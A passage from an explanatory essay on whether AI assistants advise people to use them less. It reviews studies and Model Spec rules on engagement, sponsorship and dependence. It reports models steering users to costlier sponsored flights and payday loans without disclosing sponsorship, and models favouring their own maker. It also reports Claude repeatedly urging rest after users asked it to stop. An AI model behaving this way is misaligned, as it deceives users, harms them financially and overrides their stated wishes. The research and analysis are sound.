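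Quiroz-Gutierrez thought the first two explanations unlikely, because Claude cannot see how much a person has been using it and because Anthropic had just arranged for more computing capacity. Neither reason is decisive, since training could teach a model to end long chats even if it cannot see a person's usage, and RTTNews reported that rising demand had caused several outages that year. Liphardt's explanation is also incomplete, because other companies' models were presumably trained on much the same books.

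Better evidence came from Sam McAllister of Anthropic, who wrote on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. According to the blog Noqta, he also said that Claude was "often wrong" when it did this. Anthropic would have had less reason to disown the behaviour if it had planned it. PCWorld compared the behaviour to ChatGPT's earlier habit of bringing up goblins, which OpenAI traced to instructions for a retired "nerdy" personality that had ended up in the training of later models.

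The sceptic's conclusion is false as a general claim, because for months a commercial assistant advised people to stop using it for the night, sometimes repeatedly. The episode is much weaker evidence that a company would choose to build such an assistant, since Anthropic regarded the behaviour as a fault. But a desire for more use is a poor explanation for why Anthropic wanted to fix it. On a flat subscription, a coder who works through the night costs Anthropic money, and telling a user at breakfast time to go to sleep is bad advice under any business model.

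How Anthropic fixes this matters for the teacher. If Claude had access to the current time and his wake-up time, it could advise him to sleep only on nights when he needed it. Training Claude never to mention rest would be simpler, but then he would get no such advice even at one in the morning. Users have tried something similar with custom instructions. PCWorld shared one that tells Claude not to comment on sleep or suggest breaks, and reported that such instructions had mixed results. If Claude keeps telling someone to rest after they have asked it to stop, it is overriding a stated interest, even if that person is tired.

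### Tests of the cheaper kinds of advice

Anecdotes can't show how often assistants give such advice, and formal tests cover some kinds of advice better than others. The evidence on whether assistants end a conversation when the task is done is mostly about follow-up offers. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* lists typical ones, including "Want me to check back tomorrow with an update?" This offer arranges another visit, while an offer to shorten a summary only adds a message to the current conversation.

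An assistant can also prolong a conversation while seeming careful. LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?* imagines someone who wants to quit their job to trade shares after three profitable months. The reply "built to keep you talking" calls this exciting, then asks which markets the person trades in and about their gut feeling on the risk. The question about risk sounds responsible, but the assistant could have said straight away that three months is too short to tell skill from luck. The person might then have closed the app and kept their job.

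*A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* reports that in HumaneBench's late 2025 results, nearly all the models encouraged people to keep chatting when they had already done so for hours or were using AI to avoid real-world tasks. These results predate the reports about Claude and sleep. A newer model could therefore do better on the same test because of behavior that its developer considers a bug.

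*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closest to the manager's case. It used language models to write users' questions and to grade assistants' answers on six behaviours, including encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user and maintaining social boundaries. It found low to moderate support for users' agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a high total score doesn't mean that an assistant is good at every behaviour. More capable models were not consistently better.

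The Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* describes the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, a similar test for emotional support. The benchmark uses real counselling conversations to test whether a reply supports the user's own thinking or shifts coping and decisions to the model. If the teacher has quarrelled with his sister, asking what he wants her to understand would presumably score better than giving him a finished message. Both tests mainly measure how an assistant helps, and an assistant could coach the manager well through every email for ten years without ever suggesting that she try one alone.

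Companies do deliberately send some users elsewhere. Anthropic says it has added features that identify when a user might need professional support and direct them to it. Companies have the strongest reputational and legal reasons to make this kind of referral, and they rarely lose much by it, since few people see a therapist instead of using a chatbot for work. An assistant that refers users well in a crisis may still not send the manager to a colleague who knows the supplier.

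### When a sponsor pays

Researchers have studied conflicts of interest most closely in shopping. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that each model favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The user then asked the model to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

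Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models recommended it in 64% of trials with users who seemed well off, compared with 49% with users who seemed poor.

In a follow-up, the researchers gave the models the user's wealth and the size of the commission, and fitted this formula to their choices:

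log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

α is the model's baseline preference for the sponsor, and β and γ are the weights it gives to the user's money and the company's commission. Suppose the sponsored flight costs $800 and the other costs $400. For someone with $2,000, the fraction in the middle is −0.2, which counts against the sponsored flight if β is positive. For someone with $200,000, it is −0.002, so the extra cost hardly matters.

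Most models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20%, though models that already favoured the sponsor had little room to favour it more. This suggests the models were mostly following a hint in their instructions rather than working out what would earn the company the most. If so, an assistant probably won't withhold advice to cancel just because it has calculated the lost revenue. Its training or instructions would have to lead it to do so, perhaps by accident.

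When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. Most models were also poor at disclosing sponsorship. When a user asked to book a particular airline and the model suggested a sponsored alternative, it failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, though it almost never got the facts wrong.

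Two further experiments are more relevant to whether an assistant would advise using it less, because the model could either help the user itself or send them to a sponsor. In the first, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote study services when the user needed them. Every model tried to solve every problem itself, so none withheld help to bring the sponsor business. Some still added an advertisement, including Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did. In the second, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsor was a payday lender. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loan, but every other model tested did at least 60% of the time.

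The maths result is reassuring about sabotage but has little bearing on the manager's case. Solving the problem served the student in that experiment, whereas the manager's difficulty is that her assistant solves everything.

#### How far the results apply to real products

These experiments put the sponsor's interests into the model's instructions, which is not how ads in ChatGPT work. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed official documentation in May and found no live product that disclosed an open auction for placing sponsored content inside the generated text. The experiments' results apply more directly to operators such as travel sites, which write their own instructions.

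Users can also defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. The manager could likewise ask for a table comparing her current plan, a cheaper one, a rival and no assistant at all. Nobody has shown that this would work in her case, and she would have to suspect that she needs it.

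A table can be only as good as the information used to make it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used a simulated shopping assistant to examine what happens when a company influences the assistant's questions but not its final recommendation. The assistant asks about the feature on which the sponsored product does best. Even if the shopper answers truthfully and the assistant ranks the products honestly by those answers, it can pick one that suits the shopper less well. In the same way, if the manager asks her assistant whether it is worth keeping, it could ask how many hours it saves her but not whether she wants to learn to write.

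*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It argues that ChatGPT behaves like an adviser to the buyer. ChatGPT shows alternatives, doesn't invent availability and tells people when a shop can't meet their requirements, which a merchant would regard as weak selling. This counts in ChatGPT's favour, but the lost sales are other companies', whereas OpenAI would lose its own revenue if ChatGPT advised someone to cancel their subscription.

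### When the assistant's own maker is involved

In *Corporate Loyalty*, the most relevant study of that conflict, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 different prompts. Other models scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company in the story.

The analysis adjusts for the story, the model, the prompt and the judge, because Anthropic's scandals might be milder than xAI's, or Claude might be kind about everyone. After these adjustments, models favour their own company by about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale at xAI, 0.3 at DeepSeek, 0.2 at Anthropic and 0.1 at OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such bias at Google, Meta or Alibaba.

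Apart from xAI's, these effects are modest. No reader would notice 0.1 of a point in a single conversation, but the effects would add up across hundreds of millions of users. At each of the four companies, the newest model showed the least bias. This could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognizing tests, or it could be a coincidence.

In one of the 25 prompts, the user says they have a subscription, aren't sure whether to keep it, and want to know whether the story is grounds for a boycott. Finke and Casper report no separate result for this prompt, but they quote replies to a related one, which asks how the user should change their behaviour towards the company. Given a story about a customer who waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, Claude Opus 4.7 advised, "Keep your subscription." GPT-5.5 told a user not to "materially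 reduce your use of OpenAI" over a story about errors in medical applicants' grades. Both replies may be sound advice, since one billing dispute is a weak reason to give up a useful tool. Finke and Casper picked the replies as the most favourable examples from each company's newest model, so they are not typical.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic, citing "an obvious conflict of interest". Finke and Casper would like developers to train models to disclose such conflicts. Refusing is more honest than giving a biased answer, but less helpful than giving a fair one with the same disclosure. A subscriber who asks whether to cancel and gets a refusal will probably keep paying.

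The study can't show why the bias exists. A company might have trained it in deliberately, or introduced it accidentally through text that its employees wrote. The model might also have developed an unintended goal of protecting its maker's reputation.

#### Recommending a rival

In tests that involve rivals, researchers have mostly asked for opinions about models in general. *DarkBench* includes "brand bias" prompts, in which Kran and colleagues ask a model to compare leading models, rate its own abilities or name the most advanced one. A model could answer all of these modestly and still not tell the manager that a competitor's product handles her company's spreadsheets better.

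*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) looked for a less deliberate bias. On their public interfaces, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all tended to pair positive words with their own names more than with their competitors' names. The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, and they suspected that this version could not identify itself. A test run through an API may therefore miss a bias that appears in the app people use, although Finke and Casper did find a small bias in GPT-4o through the API.

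### Advice that nobody has tested

No published test seems to measure whether an assistant would tell a paying customer that a cheaper plan is enough, recommend a rival for a particular person's needs, or advise someone to stop using it for good when no scandal has prompted the question. These kinds of advice would cost the developer the most, so the weaker version of the sceptical argument remains untested in the cases where its prediction is boldest.

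A test of the question about cancelling would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write a message from someone who pays $20 a month, sends about ten short requests and wonders whether to keep paying. They would send it to ChatGPT and Claude, changing only the name of the subscription. Suppose the assistants advised cancelling at these invented rates:

| | Asked about a ChatGPT subscription | Asked about a Claude subscription |
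|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advises cancelling | 50% | 70% |
| Claude advises cancelling | 65% | 60% |

ChatGPT is 20 percentage points less likely to advise cancelling a ChatGPT subscription than a Claude subscription. Claude is 5 points less likely to advise cancelling a Claude subscription than a ChatGPT one. A real difference between the products could account for part of ChatGPT's gap, but it cancels out when the two gaps are added, leaving 25 points of combined favouritism. Answers from a third company's model would help show how much of that comes from each assistant. The researchers should use the public apps, where the models are more likely to have information about who made them.

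That test would cover only people who ask. The teacher has never asked whether he should stop, so a test of his case would have to run for weeks and record whether the assistant ever raised the subject unprompted.

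## Whether using an assistant less is good for the user

If the teacher's assistant raised his late nights, its advice would be good only if he was better off taking it. Comparing heavy users with light ones can't settle that, because loneliness may lead people to use assistants more, rather than heavy use making them lonely. An experiment can settle it by randomly assigning some people to give up their assistants.

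### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind between May and July, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 of the assistants' web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Participants earned $80 for complying for fourteen days or $5.71 for one day.

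Most of these people were more like the manager than the teacher. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
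|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | yes |
| Support from other people | +0.10 | yes |
| Interaction in person | +0.18 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | narrowly not |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | no |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | no |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | yes |

Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly, either during the two weeks or afterwards.

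A tenth of a standard deviation is a small effect. If loneliness follows a bell curve, an effect that size would move a person from the middle to about the 46th percentile, and the later figure of 0.16 would move them to about the 43rd. The teacher's friends probably wouldn't notice either change. Both estimates are also imprecise. Judging by the paper's p-values, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.19 during the two weeks, and from 0.03 to 0.30 at the follow-up. These ranges overlap so much that the rise from 0.10 to 0.16 is no evidence that the benefit grew.

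The result for loneliness is fairly fragile. Zhao and colleagues had preregistered separate predictions about loneliness and mood, so they did not adjust for testing both. The usual adjustment would have raised the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the standard cutoff of 0.05. They did adjust the follow-up result, which stayed just below the cutoff at 0.047.

The paper's abstract also reports that people spent significantly more time socializing. In the daily surveys, the average difference over the two weeks could have been due to chance. But the gap between the groups widened reliably from day to day, as one would expect if people took a while to fill the time or get used to asking each other for help.

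In the fourteen-day group, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, 41% an improvement, and 9% worse or mixed results. About 8% said they had turned to people for something they would otherwise have sought from an assistant, such as asking relatives for recipes. The manager might similarly ask the colleague who knows the supplier.

#### What the experiment can't show

Participants knew they had given up the assistant, and some may have expected to become more sociable. But if they had just been reporting what they thought the researchers were looking for, they would probably have reported better moods too.

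Dropout is a bigger concern, because 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, which had more money at stake. If those who left the one-day group were its least lonely members, abstaining would look better than it was. The researchers got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for dropouts, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

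Everyone in the study had also agreed to go without assistants for $40 a week. The study therefore excluded people who valued an assistant at more than that, and they would presumably lose the most by stopping.

Participants in the experiment were paid to abstain, which is a far stronger incentive than advice. Even with $80 at stake, only 81% of those who finished the fourteen days complied fully. An assistant that suggests a break can't pay the teacher to take it or block its competitors. Even if he stopped at eleven on its advice, he would already have spent the evening talking to it.

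The lower loneliness at the follow-up is hard to explain. People in the fourteen-day group said they were using AI much less than the other group did, but among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ reliably between the groups. Perhaps some people in the fourteen-day group had kept up the habit of asking others.

The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it was unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. ChatGPT's break reminders appear after long sessions, so they may miss people who would benefit from a break. The manager, with her two-minute visits, might gain as much from a fortnight off as someone who talks to ChatGPT all evening.

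### Heavy use and loneliness

A four-week MIT and OpenAI trial with 981 participants appears to support the same conclusion (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who used it more had consistently worse outcomes on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

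That finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because the researchers did not assign anyone an amount of use. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that heavier users were already lonelier. But a breakup in the second week could still make someone both lonelier and more talkative. The things the researchers did assign had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes, according to the paper's revised abstract. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) earlier described mixed effects of voice, and different effects for personal and non-personal conversations.

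On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the beginning. Since everyone used the chatbot, nobody can tell whether it helped or whether they would have become less lonely anyway.

#### Confiding in companions

The evidence on companion apps comes mostly from surveys. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot.

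In the paper's figures, lower well-being went with confiding among people who came for companionship, but not with heavier use in either group. Among people who came mainly for something else, heavier use went with higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.30. For those who came for companionship, the coefficient was 0.31 lower, or about zero. The coefficients for confiding were 0.08 for the first group and −0.30 for the second. The link between confiding and lower well-being appeared with only one of the paper's measures of companionship.

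Stanford (2026) summarized the study as showing that users with few offline connections "felt more lonely after" seeking emotional support from chatbots. A single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, and people who are already unhappy have more to confide.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tried to establish which changes came first by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again after twelve months on average. Those who were using it more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and less time with people went with lower well-being. This indirect link between intensity and well-being is very weak. One standard deviation more intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation more time with people went with about 0.14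 higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 for each standard deviation of intensity.

The second survey measured use, time with people and well-being at once, so the study still can't show that app use came first. The 63% dropout rate is also a problem, though most people dropped out because they had left the recruitment site.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long observational study. It suggests that loneliness led people to turn to chatbots for company, and that doing so may have made them lonelier over time.

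*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by the same team as the study of goodbyes, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Companions also may not be especially habit-forming for people who didn't seek them out. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), only 22% of the people assigned to a companion chatbot kept using it after the study, compared with 62% of those assigned to word games.

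These findings are compatible. A midnight conversation could make the teacher less lonely that night, and a year of them could still lead him to see less of his sister. But only Zhao and colleagues' experiment used random assignment to test what happens when people stop, and most of its participants weren't looking for company.

### What people learn when an assistant does the work

The manager's problem is about skill, which researchers can test more directly than loneliness. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower, which the paper equates with two grade points, and was not significantly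 faster at the tasks on average. Some people in that group spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who left all the coding to it took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39%, while those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. But the study sorted its 26 AI users into six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people. Participants also chose their own approach, and the more curious ones might have done better anyway.

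A larger study from April 2026 provides stronger evidence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more after the researchers removed the assistant without warning. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 73% and skipped 11%.

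That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed weak participants from the group working alone but not from the group with GPT-5, who could get the answers from it. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), which is the better estimate, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

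In the second experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, people chose how to use it, so the difference may not be causal. If it is, the manager can use her assistant as much as she does now, as long as it comments on her drafts, as the coaching version does, instead of writing whole drafts for her. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly uses feedback to get people to reflect on their own thinking, so that they hand less of it to an assistant.

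Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after they lost the assistant, and participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they may have been annoyed rather than less able. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment over the months it would take the manager to lose, or fail to develop, the ability to write a difficult email. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI improved people's work on tasks that included writing a welcome email, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. So the manager probably isn't learning much from the drafts she sends, but the study doesn't show that her own writing is getting worse.

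*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. A flat subscription encourages more use because every extra request is free.

Companies would have trouble seeing any of this in their own data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover enormous numbers of people but show only the work they produce with AI, while controlled studies can measure what people learn but include few participants.

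### What people would give up

Using an assistant less can also make users less productive. Shen and Tamkin list experiments in which call centre workers with AI resolved 15% more issues, consultants completed 12.2% more tasks, and programmers at large companies produced 26.8% more. In another study, programmers finished a task 55.5% faster. Anthropic's estimate that AI can speed up some tasks by 80% comes from observing Claude conversations, not from an experiment.

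Less experienced workers tend to gain the most from this help, and they also have the most to learn. If an assistant advised them to work alone, they would lose more today than an expert would, but they might also benefit more in five years.

Whether the manager benefits from using the assistant less depends on how much less she uses it. Suppose an email takes her twelve minutes alone and two with the assistant. Writing all ten of the week's emails herself would add 100 minutes to her work, while writing two herself would add 20 and still give her regular practice. The experiments compare having an assistant with not having one, so they don't show whether two emails a week is enough practice.

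Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up assistants worked about the same number of hours. Without a fast tool, they may have gotten less done in that time, but the paper reports no measure of output.

### The objection from paternalism

Even if better studies showed that the average user would gain from using an assistant less, it wouldn't follow that the assistant should bring it up. Critics could call doing so paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. That objection is much weaker against advice than against blocking access, because people can ignore advice. It hardly applies to the manager, because the assistant would only be reminding her of a goal she had told it about. It applies more to the teacher, who hasn't asked for anything like that.

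#### Averages and individuals

Using an assistant less affects people differently, so the average effect is a poor guide for any one person. After two weeks without assistants, as many people described no change in their social lives as described an improvement. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces and found that signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement for most of them, but not for those on the rosters of elite competitions.

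Advising only the people who show signs of trouble is difficult when trouble is rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. If a detector caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 5,000. Fewer than 3% of the people it flagged would show signs of heightened attachment.

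Whether that is acceptable depends on the response. If 5,000 people read one gentle sentence they didn't need, the harm is slight, and 135 people may benefit. Locking all of them out would do much more harm.

#### Resistance

Advice can also backfire by provoking what psychologists call reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to threaten their freedom, which can make them more determined to carry on. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots respond to people's plans, treats feedback style as a trade-off between engaging people and provoking reactance.

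Users can resent an assistant's concern as easily as its criticism. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, one participant told a chatbot, "I don't need you to rescue me," and later felt that it was blaming them. Users' complaints about Claude's advice to go to sleep had a similar tone. Someone who resents such advice may also stop telling the assistant about their problems, or switch to one that never gives it.

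This is a stronger reason to avoid repeating advice than to avoid giving it once, because a friend who mentions the time and then drops the subject isn't nagging.

#### What the assistant doesn't know

People usually advise someone on their habits only when they know something about that person's life, but an assistant may have only the current conversation to go on. A teacher who talks to it for two hours could be lonely, planning a term's lessons or awake with a sick child.

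Session length is also a weak sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may be more informative. An assistant needs memory across conversations to track either. It could then notice that the teacher now asks it about every disagreement with his sister, but it would have to keep a record of his habits that he might not want it to have.

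The model's lack of information is a reason for it to ask before advising. The teacher can answer "Do you have to be up early tomorrow?" in a few seconds, and his answer supplies the missing fact.

#### Abrupt endings

The most serious risk is to people who already depend on a chatbot. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed posts from five online communities about companions that had shut down or changed. When Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a teenager's suicide, several users described it as "absolute hell". The paper describes the ban as necessary but argues that the company should have designed a proper ending. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), some users felt "pushed away" by a companion after an update made it more distant.

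General assistants can have the same effect when a safety rule interrupts a conversation. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a distressed person who has been confiding in a chatbot may take a sudden scripted refusal as rejection, just when they have nobody else to talk to.

This evidence consists of posts and argument, and people who coped well had less reason to post. The participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment stopped using ChatGPT abruptly and were slightly less lonely afterwards. But they had volunteered, knew when they could come back, and had mostly used it for practical tasks, so their experience is weak evidence that someone who suddenly lost their main confidant would cope as well. For that person, it is much safer for the assistant to reply in full and then suggest calling a friend than to refuse to go on.

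### Trials of break reminders

Nobody seems to have published a trial of break reminders in an AI assistant. The closest evidence comes from gambling websites that make people pause. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* measured how long players stayed away after a forced break, during which a pop-up appeared. Players who waited for the break to end came back soonest. Those who closed the browser stayed away longer, and in most groups those who clicked a "logout" button stayed away longest.

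The players chose how to respond, so those who logged out may already have wanted to stop. Even so, a button for leaving gives such people an easy way to do it, and ChatGPT's original reminder had no such button. A forced pause is also harder to ignore than a box that users can dismiss.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human have no better support. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, two researchers argue that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them. They think such reminders could distress people who turn to a chatbot out of loneliness. They base their argument on related research and call for studies to test it.

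A large company could easily run a trial of break reminders. It could randomly assign some users to get no reminder, the current one, or one with a button to save the conversation and stop. Weeks later, it would ask all of them about their sleep, their loneliness and whether they were glad of the breaks. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect on loneliness as large as that of two weeks' abstinence. A reminder would probably have a much smaller effect. If the effect were a tenth as large, the company would need about 160,000 people per group, still a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

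## What companies' published principles say about engagement

OpenAI and Anthropic both address engagement in their published principles, the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026.

### Who writes the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first version of the Model Spec as guidelines for researchers and the people who rate answers during training. The public had two weeks to comment. One of the spec's three objectives was that the model should "reflect well on OpenAI". The nearest equivalent in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is a goal of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

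Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change. OpenAI reports that dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from across the company approves each update. The company considers public feedback but mentions no outsider who could block a change.

The Spec guides training and testing, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models and acknowledges that those models don't fully comply with the Spec. If training teaches a model to break the Spec, the company treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the Spec.

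The Spec's order of authority has five levels, from highest to lowest:

1. **Root** rules come only from the Spec. Nobody can override them in a conversation, including OpenAI.
2. **System** rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
3. **Developer** instructions come from the operator, such as the maker of the manager's email program.
4. **User** instructions come from the person typing. This level also includes defaults, such as honesty, that only an explicit instruction can override.
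5. **Guidelines** are defaults that give way to context alone.

The goal the manager set weeks ago and her request for a draft are both user instructions. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes priority, so the assistant should follow her request. But under a guideline called "Highlight possible misalignments", the assistant should briefly point out when a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, someone wants a resignation letter for tomorrow, and the assistant first reminds them that they are saving for a home. ChatGPT should therefore mention the manager's goal if it has a record of it.

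That reminder has the weakest authority of all. If the operator, here the maker of her email program, has told the model to supply a complete draft every time, that instruction overrides the reminder. Conversely, in another of OpenAI's examples, an operator has told the model to give a maths student only hints, and the model does so even when the student demands the full solution. An operator could similarly hold the manager to her goal more firmly than she can herself.

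### The "No other objectives" clause

OpenAI added a root rule called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The rule limits the assistant to goals that follow from its instructions and forbids it from pursuing revenue or upgrade sales for OpenAI or any other maker of language models. OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since, most recently in August 2026, and its notes on those updates mention no change to this rule.

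The rule's example is close to the manager's situation. A person on ChatGPT's free plan is thinking of upgrading, but is short of money and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The assistant should compare the plans and explain that the free one may be enough. OpenAI adds that the assistant may recommend a paid plan when it clearly suits the user, but should otherwise avoid steering people towards one because of the potential conflict of interest.

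This rule commits the company to giving one kind of advice that costs it money, but the commitment applies to people who ask before paying. If the manager already pays $20 a month and asks only for help with an email, the rule doesn't require ChatGPT to mention that the free plan would be enough.

#### Which time is beneficial?

The October 2025 wording of the rule doesn't mention time, but in March 2026 OpenAI described the rule more broadly, as a commitment to optimize responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The company didn't define "non-beneficial", so it's unclear what time-on-site the commitment excludes.

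OpenAI could judge in several ways whether the teacher benefited from his two hours of conversation between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. If it counts his continued typing as evidence of benefit, all of that time is beneficial and the promise excludes nothing. If it uses thumbs-up clicks, it inherits their bias towards answers that please people before any harm appears. It could ask him the next morning, when he might say that none of the conversation was worthwhile. Or its staff could decide that late-night conversations are bad for people, which he might reasonably consider none of their business.

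In practice, OpenAI makes this decision by choosing what to measure. It has said it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and a version of ChatGPT that brought the teacher back every night would score well on that measure.

The Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so its promise doesn't apply to notifications, suggested questions on the opening screen or the timing of break reminders. It also might not cover the choice between two finished models, even if OpenAI releases whichever one people return to more often.

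#### Follow-up offers and personal ties

A separate guideline encourages follow-up questions in chat, such as whether the user wants more detail. The Spec therefore permits the useful offer to confirm a delivery date, but no rule in it clearly separates such an offer from a teaser.

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", according to its notes. The company had introduced its "No other objectives" rule six months earlier, but its models still produced such phrases. The update probably shortened some conversations, and OpenAI made it anyway. It gave no figures on how much the phrases declined.

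The teacher may benefit more from "Respect real-world ties", a root rule from October 2025. It forbids the assistant to form any relationship with a user that weakens their desire or capacity for human ones. If he wrote that he had given up on his friends, ChatGPT should sympathise and ask whether he has told them how he feels. None of OpenAI's examples for this rule concerns the length of a conversation or the time of night. Under the guidance on mental health, the assistant should "never change or quit the conversation" with someone in distress. That is sensible in a crisis, but it makes it harder for ChatGPT to suggest stopping when he is upset at midnight.

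### What OpenAI's compliance tests cover

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. They divided the text into 225 points and wrote 596 short conversations to test them, with help from models such as GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

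| Model | Share of replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

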